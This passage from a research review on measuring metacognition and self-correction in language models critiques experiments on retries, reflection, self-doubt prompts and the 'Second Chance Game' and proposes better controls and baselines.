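Here πᵢ is the probability of starting with strategy i, θᵢ is its success rate, and θ̄₋ᵢ is the average success rate of the other strategies. The sum runs over all strategies. Switching helps if a failure is a sign that the solver started with a strategy worse than the alternatives.

For the earlier pair of strategies, which succeed 80 and 20 percent of the time, the formula gives the same 18-point gain from always switching if the solver starts with the better one half the time. If it starts with the better one 80 percent of the time, always switching makes no difference, and at 90 percent it lowers the success rate from 90 to 84 percent. A solver that starts with the better strategy 90 percent of the time but switches only after the weaker one fails would succeed 94.8 percent of the time. Its judgement adds 4.8 points over never switching, but an experiment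 that compared it only with always switching would show a gain of 10.8 points, more than twice as much.

The best measurements concern a related choice, when to use a memory. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller on task results to choose what to show the model for each task: nothing, past cases, general guidance or newly written guidance. The table gives GPT-5.2's success rate on the first attempt. The fixed rule is the better of always using past cases and always using guidance.

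| Benchmark | Learned | Best fixed rule | Hand-written rules | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge (conversation) | 67.4% | 63.7% | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| BBEH (reasoning) | 53.3% | 50.3% | 45.6% | 48.2% |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 51.3% | 49.6% | 47.4% | 46.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 64.8% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 53.0% |

The learned controller leads random choice by 4.8 to 11.8 points but the best fixed rule by only 0.4 to 3.7. Even those smaller leads are somewhat inflated, because the learned column reports the better of two learning methods on each benchmark. On the software bugs, nearly all of the controller's lead over random choice disappears when it is compared with a sensible fixed rule instead.

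The random controller is also a weak baseline because it chose evenly among the available actions, while a trained controller may have learned mainly that one action is usually best. A stricter baseline would use each action as often as the learned controller does, but on randomly chosen tasks. The learned controller would have to beat both this baseline and the best fixed rule to show that the timing of its decisions mattered.

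Such a controller's skill also need not belong to the model it controls. Zhao and colleagues' controller takes nine numbers as input, eight of them about the relevance, quality and variety of the stored memories, and learns from external feedback. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to read another model's reasoning as it unfolds and tell it to continue, be brief, skip ahead or stop. This controls effort rather than the choice of strategy. The controller was trained alongside a 7-billion-parameter model and then, without further training, raised the average accuracy of a different model, Qwen3-14B, by 2.9 points while halving the length of its output. Whatever the controller had learned to detect was visible in the text. Before crediting an agent with monitoring its own strategies, researchers should therefore give an outside controller the same log and check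 whether the agent decides better than the controller when to switch.

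## Check whether the correction repairs the fault that was found

If a model detects a fault in its work, its revision should remove that fault more often than another attempt would. To test this, researchers need to record what was wrong with each first attempt and whether the second has the same fault.

### Eight models replace rejected questions

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, ran such a test on a writing task. They asked eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published test item. The models invented items in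 half of the 64 sessions and looked for existing trick questions from outside the test in the other half.

Each session began with four items. Three judge models checked them, and an item failed if any judge found that it broke a rule. The model under test then explained each failure and wrote advice as keywords, as an explanation and as step-by-step instructions. It tried again with each kind of advice, and once more with only a request to replace the failed items.

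Averaged over the four kinds of retry, the pass rate rose from 23.0 to 44.1 percent. As in Renze and Guven's experiment, it could not fall. If every retry had the same 23 percent chance of success as a first attempt, the rate would have reached 40.7 percent. For invented items, the rate rose from 17.2 to 28.1 percent, slightly below the 31.4 percent given by the same calculation. For existing questions, it rose from 28.9 to 60.2 percent, well above the calculated 49.4 percent, perhaps because each rejection rules out one familiar riddle.

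Of the 567 revisions that failed, 484 (85.4 percent) had the same kind of fault as the original. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from chance successes, with little detection and repair of errors.

### How much repetition to expect by chance

Failed revisions will often repeat the original kind of fault by coincidence, because a few kinds account for most failures. Suppose eight of ten rejected items copied a published question and two were too complicated, and the ten failed revisions have the same mix of faults. If the revisions' faults were unrelated to the original ones, they would still match in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of cases.

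Weatherhead and colleagues estimated this figure with a permutation test. They divided the failed revisions into eight groups, one for each combination of task version and retry style. Within each group, they shuffled the fault labels among the revisions and counted how many matched the original faults. Over 10,000 shuffles, the average match rate was 74.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 72.1 to 77.3. The observed rate was 10.7 points above chance.

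But the shuffling mixed different models together. One model might always copy published questions while another always writes overcomplicated ones, with both failing equally often. Every failed revision would then repeat the original fault, but shuffling across the two models would predict a repeat only 50 percent of the time. The extra repeats would come from each model's habits, and would also appear under blind resampling. Shuffling within each model and prompt would remove this problem, but the faults that blind resampling produces would be an even better benchmark.

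### What the repeat rate leaves out

The 85.4 percent figure covers only revisions that failed. If a model repaired 90 of 100 faults and repeated nine of the other ten, its repeat rate would be 90 percent. A fairer measure counts every retry. In the experiment, 197 of the 256 original items failed. If the models retried each of these once in every style, which fits the reported gain, the published counts imply the following results.

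| Retry style | Valid item | Same kind of fault | Different fault | Original fault removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 54 | 127 | 16 | 36% |
| Instructions | 47 | 127 | 23 | 36% |
| Keywords | 51 | 122 | 24 | 38% |
| Explanation | 69 | 108 | 20 | 45% |

Explanations removed the original fault more often than a plain retry did, while instructions and keywords removed it about as often as a retry. The published comparison of pass rates shows the same pattern, although the advantage of explanations was not statistically significant within six of the eight models. This is modest evidence that a diagnosis can help. The explanations may also have worked by restating the rules. An experimenter could test this by supplying an explanation of another item's failure.

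The judges may have inflated the repeat rate. They agreed moderately with human coders (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), about as well as two human coders agreed with each other before discussing their differences (0.55). If a judge wrongly treats a certain style of riddle as copied, it will probably reject the revision for the same reason, and the judge's mistake will look like the model's failure to repair a fault.

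The judges also detected the faults, so the experiment shows little about whether the models would have noticed them on their own. In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads and wrote that the riddle was not part of the test, although it is. After the rejection, the model justified the same choice and submitted the riddle again. It had correctly stated the rule against copying but applied it using a false premise about the riddle.

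Repetition above chance is evidence against both strategy diversification and monitoring. If the retries had mainly made the attempts more varied, the models should have moved from one kind of fault to another, and the repeat rate should have been close to the benchmark or below it. Stable habits and anchoring fit the result better.

### Separate repairs from damage

In most experiments the model reviews its right answers too, and a single total then hides how many it spoils. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, divide the result into two measures. The Confidence Level (CL) is the share of right first answers that are still right after review, and the Critique Score (CS) is the share of wrong first answers that become right. They determine the final accuracy:

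final accuracy = initial accuracy × CL + (1 − initial accuracy) × CS.

The table gives invented counts for 100 questions, of which each model first answers 60 correctly.

| Model | Right, stays right | Right, becomes wrong | Wrong, becomes right | Wrong, stays wrong | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 4 | 36 | 64 |
| Restless | 44 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 64 |
| Selective | 58 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 78 |
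| Blind resampling | 45 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 60 |

The cautious and restless models have the same final score, but the restless one repairs five times as many errors and changes 16 right answers to wrong ones. The blind row describes a model that resamples its answers without any monitoring and has a 90 percent chance of being right on half the questions and a 30 percent chance on the other half. It keeps 75 percent of its right answers and corrects 37.5 percent of its wrong ones, because its right first answers come mostly from the easier questions. A Confidence Level above the Critique Score is therefore not evidence of monitoring. The selective model does show evidence of monitoring, because it beats blind resampling on both measures.

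Real models also differ in ways that overall accuracy doesn't show. When asked GSM8K questions a second time, DeepSeek-7B-Chat fell from 61.2 to 60.9 percent accuracy and GLM4-9B-Chat from 64.9 to 63.7. DeepSeek kept 95.9 percent of its right answers and corrected 5.6 percent of its wrong ones, while GLM4 kept 87.9 percent and corrected 19.0. The prompt only repeated the question, so the models may have changed their answers without criticizing the first ones.

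In three tests by Yang and colleagues, a prompt that encouraged Llama 3 8B to criticise its answers raised its average Critique Score from 29.3 to 48.7 percent but lowered its average Confidence Level from 90.9 to 67.8 percent. A prompt that encouraged confidence had the reverse effect. A higher Critique Score may therefore mean only that the model has become more likely to change its answers.

### Find the faulty step and replace it

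A model that changes a wrong answer to a right one hasn't necessarily repaired the fault it found. It might have blamed a correct step and then reached the right answer by another route. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested repair more directly in eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Each model wrote its reasoning one step at a time. If an answer key showed that the result was wrong, the model had to name the first faulty step. A program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from the remaining text without seeing its diagnosis.

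This procedure produced what the researchers call a self-correction lift of 15 to 31 percent. For comparison, they joined the same steps into one continuous text and asked the model to quote the faulty passage. The version with separate steps corrected 34 percent more wrong solutions than the continuous version. Both versions used the answer key and started from the same solutions, so the chance to retry alone does not explain the difference.

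To measure how much the model's choice of step contributes, an experimenter could instead delete the solution from a randomly chosen step onward. The random cuts should come as early on average as the model's own, because an earlier cut lets the model redo more of its work. If the model's cuts lead to more right answers than the random ones, its diagnosis contains useful information about where the fault is.

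Models can also correct errors that they rarely detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 82 percent of its errors and a Claude model 10 percent, yet both corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Because GPT-3.5 and the Claude model had similar correction rates despite the large gap in detection, many of their corrections probably came from simply trying again.

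### Reflection within one answer

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" partway through an answer. Comparing the accuracy of answers with more and less of this reflection is misleading, because harder questions lead to more of it. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that reflection made up 25.8 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning steps on easy GSM8K questions and 37.5 percent on hard ones. Answers with more reflection were less accurate overall, but the correlation disappeared among questions of similar difficulty.

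The researchers then changed the amount of reflection on the same questions:

1. They labelled reasoning steps as reflective if they contained certain keywords.
2. They averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) at the start of reflective steps, and subtracted the average for other steps. The difference gives a "reflection direction".
3. While the model wrote a new answer, they added or subtracted a multiple of this direction at the start of each step.

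The table shows the effect of their strongest suppression on MATH-500.

| Model | Normal accuracy | With less reflection | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.0% | 82.1% | −31.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 91.4% | 89.2% | −32.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.1% | 92.7% | −20.9% |

Much of the reflection was therefore unnecessary, especially in the largest model. The 8B model lost 6.8 points on questions of medium difficulty, 3.2 on easy ones and 0.2 on hard ones, which it rarely solved anyway.

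Suppressing reflection also shortened the rest of the reasoning. In two smaller models where Yan and colleagues counted reflective and other tokens separately, suppression removed 75 to 85 percent of the reflective text and 34 to 44 percent of everything else. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the loss of ordinary reasoning. A useful control would remove the same amount of ordinary reasoning while leaving the reflection alone.

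Increasing reflection can help models that rarely reflect. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *From Emergence to Control* to raise Qwen2.5 7B's score on MATH-500 from 44.8 to 56.8 percent, while its answers became about twice as long. Forcing the model to continue by adding "wait" made the answers even longer but raised the score only to 46.0 percent, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. DeepSeek-R1-7B, which already reflected often, gained only 0.8 points while generating 2.5 times as much text. Zhu and colleagues did not compare either gain with majority voting using the same amount of compute.

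### Cut the answer short

Stopping the model when it first reaches an answer is another way to measure the value of later reflection. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. It used another model to find each possible final answer in the reasoning, and counted the text after the first one as reflection. More than 90 percent of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. Together they raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens.

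The 2 percent figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because many reflections follow answers that are already right. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. Since 19.1 percent of those first answers were wrong, continuing made up for about a fifth of the errors. Some of this substantial improvement might also have come from spending the same tokens on a fresh attempt.

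Kang and colleagues also found more reflection on easier problems, while Yan and colleagues found the opposite. Their different definitions of reflection explain at least part of the conflict. Kang and colleagues counted only text after the first answer, and an easy problem leaves more room for such text because the first answer comes early. Yan and colleagues counted keywords throughout the reasoning. Kang and colleagues' definition also misses any checking the model does before its first answer.

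Training on reflective text may improve a model without making it better at correcting itself. When Kang and colleagues trained two models on reasoning with six candidate answers per problem instead of one, accuracy rose by about 4 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3. Increasing the share of training examples in which reflection fixed an error had no clear effect on how often the models fixed their own errors.

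### Why counting phrases is weak evidence

Researchers sometimes treat phrases that admit a mistake as signs of monitoring. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to continue from the first part of its failed solutions and reach the right answer. They compared it with a model trained only on successful solutions. On one set of contest problems, the model trained on failed solutions wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the other model, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. They take this as evidence that the model can actively monitor its reasoning. It was also more accurate, but they did not check whether the phrases came before real repairs. The training examples may have taught the model to use such language whenever its reasoning became long or difficult.

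Keywords are also an imprecise way to find reflection. Yan and colleagues compared their keyword labels with those of a judge model. The judge labelled only 64.8 percent of the keyword-labelled steps as the start of a reflection, and the keywords found 59.0 percent of the reflections the judge identified.

Real changes of approach are also much rarer than the phrases suggest, and they often fail to help. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million reasoning traces from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A judge model found a change of strategy in about 6.3 percent of them, and these traces were usually less accurate than the rest. Problem difficulty could explain this, since models are more likely to change strategy on problems that are hard for them.

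The researchers also showed models their first answers and told them to reconsider. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the first answer had high entropy. But an answer with unusually high entropy may be an unusually poor sample, so a fresh attempt would tend to be better even without reconsideration. Having the models answer the same questions again without seeing their first answers would show how much of the gain remains.

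Before treating a self-correction phrase as evidence of metacognition, an experimenter should check whether the model had made an error at that point, whether it identified the actual error, and whether the text that followed fixed it. The experimenter could then generate many continuations from the same point, blocking the phrase in half of them. If the model repairs the error equally often with and without the phrase, the phrase is only stylistic.

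### Show the same error as someone else's

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because nothing prompts it to check. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues.

Tsui's "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the two correction rates. If a model corrects 80 percent of errors in the user's message and 20 percent in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75 percent. The average across 14 ordinary models was 64.5 percent, so these models often had the knowledge to correct an error but did not use it. The gap was small in reasoning models and sometimes reversed.

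The result is more about a model's position in the conversation than its access to its own thinking. The experimenter supplied the errors in both conditions, so the "own" errors were not the model's. The model also has to respond to a user's message, but it can end its own reply once that reply contains an answer. Tsui therefore limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. The word contains no information about the fault, and the experimenter chose when to add it, so the model can start a correction without having detected anything. Every example also contained an error, so a model that disputed everything would have done well. Adding correct answers to the test would show how often "Wait" makes the model replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

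Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Some of these successes may be due to ordinary variation between attempts, because the test included only errors the models had failed to correct the first time.

A fuller experiment would vary authorship and position separately. Each model would review its own solutions and those of an equally accurate model, and both kinds would appear sometimes as the reviewing model's own reply and sometimes as the user's message. Half of the solutions in each condition should be right, and the wrong ones should be equally hard to fix. If a model did better on its own solutions in both positions, that would suggest it has some special information about its errors, though familiarity with its own style of reasoning could produce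 the same result.

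## Separate self-doubt in a prompt from an instruction to check

In Tsui's experiment, the single word "Wait" was enough to start many corrections. Prompts that researchers call metacognitive are usually much longer and combine several requests. One might tell a model that it is unsure of its answer and should check its work carefully. If accuracy rises, the cause could be the expression of doubt, the ordinary instruction to check, or a longer answer with more working. Comparing this prompt with a plain one can show whether it improves accuracy, but can't separate these explanations.

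### Metacognitive Prompting

Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, introduced a prompt that lists five steps for the model to follow in a single response:

1. Clarify its understanding of the text.
2. Make a preliminary judgement.
3. Critically assess that judgement, and reassess it if unsure.
4. Confirm the final answer and explain the reasoning.
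5. Rate its confidence from 0 to 100 percent and explain the rating.

Experiments on Metacognitive Prompting used four models, including GPT-4, and ten sets of language tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The main baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, which adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. Metacognitive Prompting scored 4.8 to 6.4 percent higher than this baseline, so a baseline score of 70 would rise by about 3 to 4 points.

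Only the third step mentions being unsure, and it also includes an instruction to reassess. The other steps require an interpretation, a provisional answer, an explanation and a rating, which the baseline does not. Wang and Zhao did not test the steps separately. They also report "the best result after multiple experimental iterations", which can exaggerate a difference between methods.

Longer answers probably don't explain the whole gain. With five worked examples, the method beat a majority vote over ten chain-of-thought answers by 2.2 to 3.5 percent, even though ten answers probably contain more text than one five-step response. But the worked examples also followed the five steps, so the model may have learned more about the task from them.

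The confidence ratings give more direct evidence about monitoring. According to the published totals, the models gave low ratings to 17 percent of their wrong answers and 8 percent of their right ones. This gap is small and may come from lower ratings on the harder datasets. Wang and Zhao also describe cases in which reassessment replaced a correct first judgement with a wrong one. They do not count the errors that reassessment corrected, so its net effect is unknown.

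The gain has not carried over to every task. Ohtani, Sakurai and Oyama (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Metacognitive Prompting in Causal Inference*, found that the method was not necessarily effective on questions about necessary and sufficient causes. Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, tried it on GSM8K, where Llama 3 8B scored 74.3 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for chain-of-thought, and Qwen3 8B scored 88.4 percent, compared with 90.9 percent.

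Elenjical and colleagues also propose a compound prompt with phases for planning, monitoring and evaluation. They report that it tripled the rate of successful self-correction, with 12 of 24 errors corrected, compared with 7 of 43 for the other prompts combined. But each prompt produced its own set of errors, which may not have been equally easy to fix. With chain-of-thought alone, 3 of 12 errors were corrected, and these samples are too small to distinguish that rate from 12 of 24.

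### A monitor based on Flavell's theory

In *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, Oh (2025) turned John Flavell's account of metacognition into a program that runs a model in cycles. On 659 GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.4 percent with this program and 68.4 percent with Self-Refine. The two methods differed in several ways.

| | Flavell-style monitor | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Before solving | Rates difficulty, names the concepts needed and picks a strategy from a list | Nothing |
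| Temperature | 0.3 to 0.5, rising with rated difficulty | 0.3 |
| Token limit per solution | 400 to 800, rising with rated difficulty | 800 |
| Review | Four numerical scores and a comment | A written critique |
| Stops after | An average score of at least 0.85, or three cycles | Positive feedback, or three cycles |
| Average time per problem | 9.6 seconds | 7.0 seconds |

The program solved about 70 percent of the problems in its first cycle, and Oh suggests that monitoring led to better first solutions. But the model rates the difficulty before working on the problem, so the rating may depend entirely on surface cues. The list of strategies also helps the model. GPT-4 compiled it by labelling GSM8K problems with the skills they require, such as "percentage calculations".

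A shuffled control could test whether the model's difficulty ratings and strategy choices help because they fit the problem. Each problem would get the rating and strategy the model gave for a different problem, with everything else unchanged. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain would not come from the model's assessment of the particular problem.

The experiment also needs a single ordinary answer as a baseline, because Oh compared the program only with Self-Refine and another method of self-checking. In Elenjical and colleagues' experiment, the older Llama 3 8B scored 80.7 percent on GSM8K with a standard prompt. The prompts and token limits differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the monitor may have beaten Self-Refine without beating an ordinary answer.

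### Doubt and checking in separate conditions

Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi (2027), in *DoubtBench*, tested doubt and checking separately. A program generated 6,400 tasks of 33 types, such as updating a list, switching between rules or finding an inconsistency in a log. It determined each answer before writing the question, so scoring was exact. Every prompt began with the same text and continued in one of four ways:

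| | No instruction to check | Instruction to check |
|---|---|---|
| **No doubt** | Neutral | Checking |
| **Doubt** | Doubt | Doubt and checking |

The doubt sentence only expressed uncertainty, and the checking sentence only asked the model to verify its answer. A fifth condition told the model to check its answer but not to write out its working. Ahuja and colleagues combined all five conditions with two versions of each task, a minimal request and one that asked for visible intermediate steps. Each model therefore answered every task ten times, always at temperature zero.

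The four main conditions form a factorial design, which tests every combination of the components. As *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains, such a design can measure interactions, meaning how far a joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. The main measure in DoubtBench is the conditional doubt effect:

conditional doubt effect = accuracy with doubt and checking − accuracy with checking alone.

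A positive value means the doubt sentence helped even when the model already had an instruction to check. Each model's overall figure is the average over the two versions of the task.

### Qwen and Phi

With the minimal request, the doubt sentence alone raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by 12.1 points over a neutral prompt. A researcher who made only that comparison would have concluded that self-doubt had a large benefit. But the instruction to check raised accuracy by 15.0 points on its own, and adding doubt to it contributed only another 0.6. If the separate effects had added up, the combined prompt would have gained 27.1 points. It gained 15.6, an interaction of −11.5 points, so the two sentences must have had largely overlapping effects.

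Adding self-doubt to the instruction to check changed accuracy little on average, but it turned 551 wrong answers right and 514 right answers wrong, together about one task in six. The difference between these counts was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

Both sentences may have helped by leading Qwen to write out more working. Averaged over the two versions of the task, the instruction to check added 7.7 points, so it must have added only about 0.4 when the request already asked for intermediate steps. With the minimal request, prohibiting written working lowered Qwen's score by about 40 points. The benefit of the instruction to check may therefore have come mostly from working through the problem rather than from verifying an answer.

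Phi 3.5 Mini shows the opposite pattern. With the minimal request, doubt alone changed its accuracy by −0.3 points, but adding doubt to an instruction to check raised it by 5.3 points. A study without the combined condition would have missed this benefit. When the request asked for intermediate steps, adding doubt to the checking instruction changed accuracy by only −0.1 points, so here too the doubt wording may have helped by encouraging more working. Comparing the length of Phi's answers across conditions would help test this.

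Phi's gains by type of task don't suggest better error detection either. Averaged over both requests, adding doubt to the instruction to check raised accuracy by about 6 points on tasks that involved memory, distractions or changes of rule. It barely changed accuracy (−0.2 points) on tasks about finding errors and inconsistencies. But those errors were in material supplied with the task, so the result is only weak evidence about whether Phi could find its own.

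### No consistent effect across models

The table gives the effects for all six models, in percentage points. The two Tulu models share a Llama 3.1 base and differ in their later training, so they are not independent replications.

| Model | Checking alone, average | Doubt added to checking, minimal request | Doubt added to checking, steps requested | Doubt added to checking, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
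| Qwen2.5 7B | +7.70 | +0.58 | −3.44 | −1.43 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.51 | −0.09 | −0.84 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.45 | −1.58 | −0.27 | −0.92 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | +0.45 | +5.31 | −0.14 | +2.59 |
| Tulu 3 SFT 8B | −0.12 | +1.13 | +0.95 | +1.04 |
| Tulu 3 DPO 8B | +1.79 | +2.52 | +0.50 | +1.51 |

The doubt sentence's overall effect on accuracy ranged from −1.43 to +2.59 points and was statistically significant in every model except Mistral. The direction of the effect depended on the model, the task, and often the rest of the prompt. In Llama, adding doubt to the checking instruction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the error-finding tasks and lowered it by 8.4 points on tasks that required learning a new rule.

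Some of these differences depend on how the tasks are formatted. Ahuja and colleagues rewrote 330 tasks in two other formats without changing the answers. The conditional doubt effect typically moved by about 1.5 points, which is at least as large as the overall effect in most of the models. The direction of the effect differed across the three formats in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and request.

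Truncated answers, which counted as wrong, are a particular problem for Llama. With the minimal request, 4.8 percent of its answers hit the length limit after the checking prompt, compared with 10.1 percent when the prompt also expressed doubt. When Ahuja and colleagues analysed only complete answers, the conditional doubt effect with intermediate steps requested changed from −0.27 to +1.15 points. Truncation rose similarly for Tulu 3 SFT with the minimal request, from 0.1 to 7.8 percent, so its gain of 1.13 points may be an underestimate.

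The experiment used only one doubt sentence and one checking sentence, and had no neutral text of equal length for comparison. No model had more than 8 billion parameters. The results therefore apply only to these sentences and small models.

### Conditions to add

A stronger experiment would keep the original conditions and add several others, each combined with the instruction to check.

| Added to the instruction to check | What it helps rule out |
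|---|---|
| Neutral text as long as the doubt sentence | An effect of prompt length |
| A sentence expressing confidence | An effect of any remark about the model's certainty |
| A request for more detailed working | An effect of longer answers |
| Several paraphrases of the doubt sentence | A peculiarity of one wording |

Existing studies offer examples of how to write the neutral text. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) paired a reminder meant to reduce a reasoning error with a text of roughly equal length that asked only for things like a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) compared prompts about particular strategies with a baseline made up of a long generic prompt and five paraphrases of it.

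A placebo prompt can itself lower accuracy, so the experiment should keep the plain prompt as well. Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which way each letter E was facing on a chart. A detailed prompt scored 98.6 percent. A placebo version, which left out only the rule for working out the direction, scored 50.1. A plain, minimal prompt scored 74.8, so the detailed prompt beat the placebo by 48.5 points but the plain prompt by only 23.8. The rule alone did about as well as the full prompt, so the other instructions added almost nothing to it.

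The apparent benefit of a short cue also depends on the baseline. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 3B had an accuracy of about 0.40 after a cue to reflect, 0.30 after neutral words, and 0.05 after a cue to answer immediately, such as "Answer". Reflection therefore appears to add about 10 percentage points when compared with neutral words, but about 35 when compared with the cue to answer immediately.

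The experimenter should paraphrase both the doubt and the instruction to check. Five wordings of each give 25 combined prompts. The experimenter can compare each prompt with its checking sentence alone, then report the average effect and how much it varies between wordings. The experimenter should choose the wordings before seeing any results, and both people and models could write them. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used both human-written and model-written sentences expressing a user's emotions, and both kinds usually changed accuracy only slightly.

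### What a positive effect would leave open

Even if doubt improved accuracy after all these controls, the model might not be monitoring itself. The doubt sentence is the same for every task, so it contains no information about which answers are wrong. It could still make the model more likely to write in a careful style, because people often express doubt before working through a problem slowly. That style could prevent errors without the model detecting any.

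A lack of effect would not rule out monitoring either, since a model that already checks its work may gain nothing from a reminder to doubt itself.

A test for monitoring must measure whether doubt helps the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model withdraws 30 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. If a sentence of self-doubt in the prompt raises these figures to 50 and 30 percent, the gap is still 20 points, and the model has only become more cautious. If only the first figure rises, to 50 percent, the model has become more selective, although it could still be relying on surface cues in the questions.

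## Test whether a model can avoid an earlier answer it cannot see

A model that can see its failed answer can read it and give a different one. If the experimenter hides the answer and still asks for a different one, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then give another answer. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the first step is monitoring and the second is control. Hiding the answer also removes the anchoring that lowered scores in many of the retry experiments.

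### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, turned this idea into a test called the Second Chance Game:

1. The model answers a set of questions at temperature zero, and a program records the answers.
2. The program shows the model one of the questions again, with the earlier answer blanked out.
3. The prompt tells the model that its answer was incorrect and asks for a different one.
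4. The program checks whether the new answer differs from the recorded one.

The model doesn't remember the first round, so it can identify its earlier answer only by predicting it from the question. It gets the same notice whether that answer was right or wrong, so the notice, unlike the one in Renze and Guven's experiment, doesn't show which answers need changing. The main measure is how often the answer changes rather than how often it is correct.

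Some answers would change anyway, because the second prompt is worded differently from the first. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, in which the prompt states that the response was lost in transmission and asks the model to choose again. The normalised change rate compares the two:

normalised change rate = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate).

If a model changes 20 percent of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50 percent in the game, its normalised change rate is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1, and one that changed equally often in both versions would score 0.

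A high score can also come from guessing. A model that ignored the question and picked one of four options at random would change its answer 75 percent of the time. With the same neutral rate of 20 percent, its normalised change rate would be 0.69.

### Three rival strategies

Ackerman considers three ways a model could change its answers more often without predicting them. It could choose at random, choose an option that looks implausible, or add random noise to its decision. Three tests help separate these from self-modelling, Ackerman's term for a model's ability to predict its own answer.

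The first test checks whether the model's new answers are right more often than random guesses, using only questions it originally got wrong. The second measures how often, when the model changed its answer, it switched to the option with the second-highest probability in the first round. A model that rules out its first choice but otherwise answers as accurately as it can should usually pick this option. The third checks whether entropy, the spread of the model's probability over the options, rose.

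| Strategy | Beats random guessing on earlier errors | Favours the earlier second favourite | Raises entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose randomly | No | No | No prediction |
| Choose something implausible | No prediction | No | No prediction |
| Add noise | No prediction | No prediction | Yes |
| Self-modelling | No prediction | Yes | No prediction |

### What flattening the probabilities would do

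This example shows why the game needs the entropy test. Suppose a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, its earlier answer was A, and the program samples its new answer. Doubling the temperature would make the model choose A less often by flattening the probabilities, without using any information about the earlier answer. A perfect self-modeller would instead remove A and rescale the other probabilities.

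| | Unchanged | Temperature doubled | A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 60% | 42.7% | 0% |
| Option B | 25% | 27.6% | 62.5% |
| Option C | 10% | 17.4% | 25% |
| Option D | 5% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Change rate | 40% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Share of changes that go to B | 62.5% | 48.1% | 62.5% |
| Entropy | 1.49 bits | 1.85 bits | 1.30 bits |

If the neutral prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, flattening produces a normalised change rate of 0.29. It also passes the second-favourite test, because 48.1 percent of the changes go to B, compared with the third expected from random choice among the other three options. The rise in entropy is the only sign that the probabilities were flattened.

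But a model that partly avoids its own answer can fail the entropy test too. Suppose it lowers the probability of A to 42.7 percent, the same as under flattening, and divides the rest among the other options in their original proportions. Its entropy rises to 1.73 bits, but the share of changes that go to B stays at 62.5 percent, whereas flattening lowers it. A stricter second-favourite test would therefore compare the observed share with the share expected from the first-round probabilities, rather than with one third.

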